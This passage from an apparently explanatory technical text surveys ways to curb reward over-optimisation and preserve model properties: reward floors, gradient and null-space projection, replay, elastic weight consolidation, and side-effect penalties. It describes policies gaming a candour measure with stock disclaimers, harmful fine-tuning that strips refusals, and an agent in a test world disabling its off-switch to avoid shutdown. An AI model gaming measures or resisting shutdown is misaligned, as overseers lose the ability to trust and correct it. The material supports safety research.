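To find the proxy points, Moskovitz and colleagues trained policies on one measure at a time and recorded the scores on both measures and the true quality during training. They fitted a surface to these data and used its highest point to set the two thresholds. Because the measures were correlated, these thresholds differed from those found by looking at each measure separately, and they gave better results. Quality levelled off early when the thresholds were 10% too low, and thresholds 10% too high led to over-optimisation.

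Another method used less compute by searching for the thresholds within a single run, periodically checking true quality and adjusting them. It worked well, but Moskovitz and colleagues caution that the range of possible thresholds was small, so the search may have started close to a good pair.

Both methods need some access to true quality. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) applies the approach to a learned reward model and also finds the threshold by comparing proxy scores with a gold model's scores. If the gold model does not measure a property that is already declining, the threshold will be too high.

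### How a floor can fail

A policy may meet a floor in whatever way is easiest. If a classifier measures candour by detecting admissions of uncertainty, the policy can add a stock disclaimer to every answer. A floor limits this better than a fixed weight does, because once the policy is safely above the floor, the multiplier falls to zero and training no longer rewards more disclaimers.

Floors usually apply to averages, so a policy could become less candid about medicine and still meet the floor if it became more candid about films. Developers can set separate floors for different kinds of prompt, but they have to know which kinds matter.

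A threshold can also become outdated. Moskovitz and colleagues found their thresholds using particular policies, and a later policy may reach the same score through different behaviour. A candour score of 6 might at first reflect real admissions of uncertainty and later reflect mostly disclaimers. Developers who train in rounds therefore need new judgements to check the thresholds as well as the reward model. They should also test the final model against each floor, because the theoretical guarantees cover the average over training, not the last policy.

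Protecting one property can speed up the loss of another. Suppose helpfulness, candour and careful sourcing compete for limited capacity, so that the squares of their levels can add up to at most 100. The policy starts with 6 for helpfulness, 6 for candour and 5.3 for sourcing, and no measure covers sourcing. Raising helpfulness to 7 adds 13 to its square, so the other two squares must fall by 13 in total. If they share the reduction equally, sourcing falls to 4.6. If a floor holds candour at 6, the whole reduction comes from sourcing, which falls to 3.9.

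### Choosing what to add

Adding more measures of the same kind soon brings little benefit. Averaging five reward models whose errors have a correlation of 0.3 would reduce the error variance to 0.44σ², but with a correlation of 0.5 the variance would stay above 0.5σ² however many models were averaged. Developers therefore gain more from measures that fail in different ways, such as reward models with different pretraining, judgements from different people, or checks against outside facts.

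A new kind of measure can also protect a previously unmeasured property. For the legal model described earlier, developers could use a program to look up each cited case in a database, then require a minimum share of the cases to be real. Adding more reward models that are given only the text would not reliably achieve this.

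## Restricting the direction of updates and penalising side effects

Besides using floors and extra reward models to change what training rewards, developers can try to stop training from changing a property at all. In the ideal case that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe, the system never changes any property outside the proxy, and the proxy assigns the properties it includes the same value as the true objective does. Any gain in the proxy is then an equal gain in true utility. This result, their Proposition 2, rests on the same condition as their method of trading the most sensitive property against the least.

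In the recommender example, holding diversity and well-being at 6 would stop the system when its spare resources ran out, at a true utility of 19.48 out of a possible 20. The restriction is more limiting if the system starts with no spare resources. From (2, 2, 2, 9.38), for example, a proxy of revenue and engagement could not rise at all.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell expect this condition to be hard to implement, because the set of properties to hold fixed is probably large and unknown. Developers of language models can approximate it for properties they have data on, by blocking updates that would change those properties. Researchers working on agents have tried to protect properties nobody has listed, by penalising actions that close off options.

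### Removing part of an update

Let g be the direction in which training would move the parameters, and let u be a direction of length one in which a protected property changes fastest. *Gradient projection* removes the part of g that lies along u:

g − (u · g)u

To protect several directions, developers convert them to perpendicular unit vectors, store these as the columns of a matrix U, and replace the gradient g with g − UUᵀg.

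Suppose a model has two parameters, the property rises fastest in the direction u = (0.6, 0.8), and training would move the model in the direction g = (1, −2). Then u · g = −1, so the step would lower the property. Projection changes the direction to

(1, −2) + (0.6, 0.8) = (1.6, −1.2)

which is perpendicular to u. For a small step, the property stays almost the same and the training objective rises at 80% of its original rate. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, prove that no other direction improves the objective faster without changing the protected quantities to first order.

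Plain projection also removes changes that would help. If g were (2, 1), the step would improve the property, but projection would turn it into (0.8, −0.6), discarding the improvement and 80% of the progress on the training objective. *ASCENT* (2026) avoids this by suppressing only the components of an update that reduce safety, with stronger penalties on the components that matter most.

In *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees*, Hao, Liu and Xu (2026) treat higher performance and lower risk symmetrically. When their gradients conflict, the method removes from each the part that opposes the other, then combines what is left. With exact gradients and small enough steps, every such update provably improves both performance and risk. The guarantee covers only the risks that the developers' constraints describe.

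### Keeping a layer's outputs the same

*Null-space projection* protects a model's outputs on chosen inputs. A typical layer of a neural network multiplies its inputs by a matrix of weights W. Developers run the original model on text that represents the abilities they want to keep, and store the layer's inputs, called activations, as the columns of a matrix K. If training changes the weights by Δ and ΔK = 0, then

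(W + Δ)K = WK

so the layer's outputs on those inputs stay the same.

For example, a layer might have two inputs, one output and a stored activation of (1, 2). The weight change Δ = (2, −1) alters the output for that activation by 2 · 1 − 1 · 2 = 0. It alters the output for a new input of (1, 0) by 2, so the layer can still learn. If developers also stored (1, 0), only a weight change of zero would keep both outputs the same, so the layer could not learn.

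The equation holds for weight changes of any size. If every layer satisfied it exactly and training changed nothing else, each layer would pass on the same values for the stored text, so the model's output on that text would not change. Real layers can rarely satisfy it exactly, because a large sample of text uses almost every input direction at least slightly. *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization* (Niu, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) therefore calculates the eigenvalues of KKᵀ, which measure how heavily the stored text uses each direction, and lets training change the weights only in directions with very small eigenvalues. This still leaves small errors, which can add up.

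### Two tests during safety training

Training a model to refuse harmful requests can weaken its other abilities, a loss called the alignment tax. Niu and colleagues tested null-space projection on Llama3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They computed the projection from 1,000 examples of general questions, mathematics and code, then ran reinforcement learning on 11,000 safety examples, with a safety classifier providing the reward. The eight methods they compared it with used the full set of about 27,000 examples.

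The table shows the Qwen results for NSPO and two of the strongest alternatives. The first two columns give the share of harmful requests that succeeded on two safety tests.

| Training | HarmBench | SORRY-Bench | School mathematics | Competition mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 13.8% | 41.9% | 81.7% | 74.8% |
| W-DOOR | 0.5% | 15.0% | 57.9% | 37.2% |
| BFPO | 11.3% | 34.3% | 83.9% | 74.6% |
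| NSPO | 0.5% | 19.5% | 82.0% | 75.1% |

W-DOOR made the model about as safe as NSPO did but made it much worse at mathematics. BFPO, which also trains on general data, preserved mathematical performance but improved safety much less. The largest drop under NSPO was 2.9 points, in Llama's instruction following.

Niu and colleagues also ran the same reinforcement learning without the projection. Without a KL penalty, the model became safe but lost much of its general ability, while adding the penalty preserved its ability but left it much less safe. The projected run appeared to move the parameters further than either of these runs, so the projection worked by limiting the direction of movement, not the distance. The projection added about 5% to the time per training step on Llama.

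However, the protected examples resembled the tests. The mathematics examples, for instance, came from the same collection as the school mathematics test. The results therefore provide little evidence about properties that the stored text did not represent, such as calibration.

Sun and colleagues tested gradient projection on Llama3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, using 10,000 safety examples. They protected two directions, one estimated from up to 200 examples of helpful answers and the other from up to 200 examples that test truthfulness. The next table gives scores for Qwen after supervised safety training followed by DPO. Higher is better in every column.

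| Training | Resisting harmful requests | Short factual questions | Following instructions | Exam questions | Robustness to altered inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 44.8 | 3.3 | 64.3 | 73.5 | 77.6 |
| Safety training | 95.5 | 0.5 | 51.9 | 72.1 | 66.9 |
| Safety training with general data | 73.2 | 3.5 | 56.9 | 70.9 | 74.9 |
| Safety training with projection | 97.1 | 3.0 | 64.0 | 70.6 | 72.4 |

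Projection preserved instruction following almost completely without weakening safety. It recovered only half of the lost robustness, and the score on exam questions fell slightly further than without projection.

The paper's headline figure, the average relative change over ten tests, exaggerates the benefit. The average was 34.0% without projection and 42.7% with it, but 7.5 points of this 8.8-point difference come from the short factual questions. Even the original model answered only 3.3% of these correctly, so a small absolute change is a large relative one. The results for instruction following are better evidence that the method works.

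### Protecting refusals while training something else

A company that fine-tunes a safe model for its own task has the opposite problem, since it wants to train an ability and protect refusals. Researchers have begun to apply similar methods here. *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation* (2025) minimises the loss on the new task while limiting how much the model's responses to harmful prompts can change. *When Safety Geometry Collapses* (2026) studies guard models, which classify content as harmful or harmless. It estimates the important directions from how the model's internal activations differ between the two kinds of content, and keeps that estimate fixed during fine-tuning.

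*RefusalGuard* (2026) reports a harder test, in which the fine-tuning data themselves were harmful. The baseline was LoRA, which fine-tunes a model by training a small set of added weights. After LoRA training, 72–79% of attacks succeeded against a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. A 14-billion-parameter model failed in the same way after LoRA training, but using RefusalGuard kept its attack success rate near zero and its refusal rate close to 100%.

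Some tests have therefore covered the reverse case, with promising results for refusals. Refusals are relatively easy to protect this way because developers have large collections of harmful prompts and can readily recognise a refusal.

### Why the protection can wear off

Gradient projection removes only the first-order change in a property, so it does not protect a property that was already at a local maximum, where all the damage is second-order.

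The sensitive directions can also change as the model moves. Suppose a model has two parameters, a property is intact anywhere on the circle of radius 1 centred at the origin, and the loss is the squared distance from that circle. At the point (1, 0), only horizontal movement leaves the circle to first order, so a projection computed there allows only vertical movement. Moving up by a small distance t puts the model at (1, t), about t²/2 outside the circle, so the loss is about t⁴/4. After the model has moved a full unit, the loss is 0.17. If developers recompute the projection after every 0.1 units, the loss after the same distance is 0.002.

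Springer and colleagues' theory predicts the same fourth-power growth, though they did not measure it in experiments. They argue that a projection has to track the sensitive directions continuously. They also tested whether overlap between a weight change and the initially sensitive directions could identify harmful fine-tuning data. In two models, with 1.7 and 3 billion parameters, the overlap mostly identified such data when training changed all the weights, but not when training used LoRA. A projection based on the same estimate of the sensitive directions might therefore miss damage from LoRA training.

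Sun and colleagues found some evidence that projections go out of date during training. When they trained Qwen with DPO, accuracy on the short factual questions fell from 3.3% to 1.6% without projection, and to 1.5% with a projection computed once. Accuracy was 2.9% when they recomputed the projection every ten steps, and 3.4% when they recomputed it every five. But when they recomputed it every two steps, instruction following was worse than with no projection.

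Guo and colleagues conclude that training examples whose gradients conflict with safety are enough to cause a model to lose refusals, but that refusals can also be lost without them. Filtering out those examples alone would therefore not prevent every loss.

Stronger protection limits how much the model can learn. As Niu and colleagues raised the number of protected examples from 500 to 2,000, the model kept more of its general ability but became less safe. Treating fewer directions as unused had the same effect.

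The examples also have to represent the right property. When Sun and colleagues protected only the direction derived from helpful answers, factual accuracy after DPO was 1.9%. Protecting only the truthfulness direction raised it to 3.2%, but the model then followed instructions less well than it did without projection. When they protected both directions, the model did well on both measures. Developers will probably have no examples chosen to represent a property they have never thought of, so they can protect it only if it depends on the same directions as a property they do protect.

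### Replay and penalties on important weights

An older way to preserve abilities is *replay*, which mixes earlier or more general training data into the new training. Sun and colleagues cite InstructGPT, OpenAI's 2022 model trained with human feedback, as an example. OpenAI added a term to the reinforcement-learning objective to reward the model for still predicting ordinary pretraining text well.

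Replay recomputes its gradient as the model changes, so it does not depend on an old estimate of the sensitive directions. But it trades off against the new objective, so developers have to choose how much weight to give replay. In the Qwen table above, adding 10,000 general examples preserved factual accuracy but reduced resistance to harmful requests from 95.5 to 73.2. Sun and colleagues report only this mixture, and a different proportion might have worked better. Replay was also slower. Supervised safety training took 1 hour 49 minutes by itself, 2 hours 56 minutes with projection and 4 hours 5 minutes with replay, which processed about six times as much text as either of the others.

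*Elastic weight consolidation* needs no old data during the new training. It estimates in advance how important each weight is to the earlier abilities, then adds a penalty for changing it:

penalty = (λ/2) · Σ Fᵢ(θᵢ − θᵢ⁰)²

where θᵢ⁰ is the weight's old value, λ sets the strength of the penalty, and Fᵢ is the weight's own entry in the Fisher information matrix. This is the earlier estimate of damage, ½ δᵀFδ, without the terms that describe how weights interact.

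Elastic weight consolidation ignores interactions between weights, so it can penalise a harmless change as heavily as a damaging one. Suppose an ability depends only on the sum of two weights. Raising one by 1 and lowering the other by 1 is then harmless, while raising both by 1 does damage. Elastic weight consolidation penalises the two changes equally. Projection would allow the first and block the second, provided it used the correct direction for the changes that affect the ability.

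### Penalising lost options

An agent that acts in the world can do damage that its objective doesn't mention, such as breaking a vase on the way to a goal. *Relative reachability*, a method from DeepMind, penalises the agent for making other states harder to reach. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, subtract β · d from the reward at each step, where

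d = average over all states z of max(reach(b, z) − reach(s, z), 0)

Here s is the current state and b is a baseline state. The function reach(s, z) is 1 if the agent is already at z, falls as the number of steps needed to reach z increases, and is 0 if z cannot be reached.

One test world has a box between the agent and its goal. The shortest route pushes the box into a corner, where it stays permanently, and a slightly longer route pushes it aside. Suppose the world has 100 states, all reachable from the baseline, and ignore travel time. If pushing the box aside makes 5 states unreachable and pushing it into the corner makes 60 unreachable, the penalties are 0.05β and 0.6β. With β = 10, the penalty for the corner is 5.5 points larger, so the agent should take the longer route unless the shorter one earns over 5.5 points more reward. A simpler penalty, based only on whether the agent can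 return to the baseline, would be at its maximum for both routes because neither push can be fully undone.

A badly chosen baseline gives the agent new incentives to misbehave. For example, if a conveyor belt in a sushi restaurant is carrying a dish to a customer and the baseline is the starting state, the agent takes the dish off the belt, because eating it is irreversible. This interference is prevented if the baseline is what would have happened had the agent never acted. But when the agent's task is to rescue a vase from the belt, some versions of the penalty then make it put the vase back on the belt after collecting its reward, because the vase would have broken without the agent.

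Krakovna and colleagues solve both problems by comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment. They simulate what would happen next in each case, so that the penalty includes delayed effects. With this baseline, relative reachability led to nearly ideal behaviour in all three worlds. The researchers chose β using a performance score that reflected the designer's true preferences, but a developer would not have such a score for unmeasured properties.

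Doing nothing is not always harmless. In an example from Krakovna and colleagues, an agent driving on a winding road receives no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, because the car would have crashed if the agent had done nothing. Their method also compares every pair of states, which is feasible only in very small worlds.

### Preserving the ability to pursue other goals

*Attainable utility preservation* (AUP) protects the agent's ability to pursue other goals instead of its ability to reach particular states. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, give the agent a set of auxiliary reward functions, which can be random. Qᵢ(s, a) is the most reward of type i that the agent could expect to collect after taking action a in state s, with later rewards counting for less. Writing ∅ for doing nothing, the agent's reward becomes

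R(s, a) − λ · Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

In the box world, suppose three auxiliary goals are worth 8, 6 and 4 to an agent that does nothing. Pushing the box into the corner changes these values to 8, 1 and 2, a total change of 7. Pushing it aside changes them to 7.5, 6 and 3.6, a total change of 0.9. With λ = 0.67, the value used in the experiments, the penalties are 0.26 and 0.03. Reaching the goal is worth 1 point. Pushing the box aside takes two more steps, which loses less than 0.01 at the experiments' discount factor of 0.996, so the agent should take this longer route.

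Turner and colleagues tested the method in five small worlds. An AUP agent that could simulate future steps behaved as intended in all of them, even though none of its random auxiliary rewards described the side effects. Five auxiliary rewards were enough for a simpler agent to behave as intended in the box world. Turner and colleagues suggest that the ability to achieve one goal tends to correlate with the ability to achieve many others, so preserving it for a few random goals can also preserve it for the one that people care about.

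The penalty applies to gains in ability as well as losses. In one of the five worlds, the agent will be shut down unless it disables an off-switch. Disabling the switch increases the agent's ability to pursue almost any goal, so a penalty on losses alone would not discourage it. But Krakovna and colleagues point out that penalising gains can also prevent desirable changes.

The simpler agent, which compared only one step, still disabled the switch. Suppose the only auxiliary reward is one point for every step that the agent stays on. With the discount factor of 0.996, staying on forever is worth 250 points. If the agent waits for one step, it can still disable the switch at the next, so waiting is worth 249. The measured change is therefore only 1, even though disabling the switch is worth 250 and never disabling it is worth 0. Simulating further inaction makes the measured change reflect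 this full difference.

*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) tested AUP in SafeLife, a game based on Conway's Game of Life with billions of possible states. Agents earned points for building or removing certain patterns of cells, and the researchers measured how much the agents disturbed green patterns that the reward ignored. AUP used a single auxiliary reward, which a neural network had learned from random exploration. The table compares AUP with ordinary PPO.

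| Task | Reward | Side effects, as a share of PPO's |
|---|---|---|
| Building patterns | higher | 28% |
| Removing patterns | about the same | about 75% |
| Building among more green patterns | lower | 63% |
| Building while new cells appear at random | 11% higher | 39% |

A simpler penalty for any change to the starting state prevented more side effects than AUP in two of the static tasks, but the agent usually earned no reward when new cells appeared at random. AUP reduced side effects in all four tasks, though the researchers tested agents on the same levels they had trained on. Side effects tended to increase with the number of training levels. Adding more auxiliary rewards did not bring the improvement the researchers expected from earlier work. The agent stopped moving when λ was large enough.

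*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) identifies three remaining weaknesses in the original method. Developers have to compute how well the agent could pursue each auxiliary goal, they have no principled way to choose λ for a given level of safety, and they get no guarantee about how often the agent will cause harm.

Preserving options is also a weaker condition than the one in Proposition 2. If the recommender lowers diversity from 6 to 0 but could restore it the next day, it has lost almost no options, so either penalty would be small. True utility would still be six points lower until diversity was restored. Either penalty would also be small for a chatbot that stops admitting uncertainty, since its next answer could always be more candid. These penalties are therefore better suited to preventing lasting damage by agents than to preserving the qualities of a model's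 answers.
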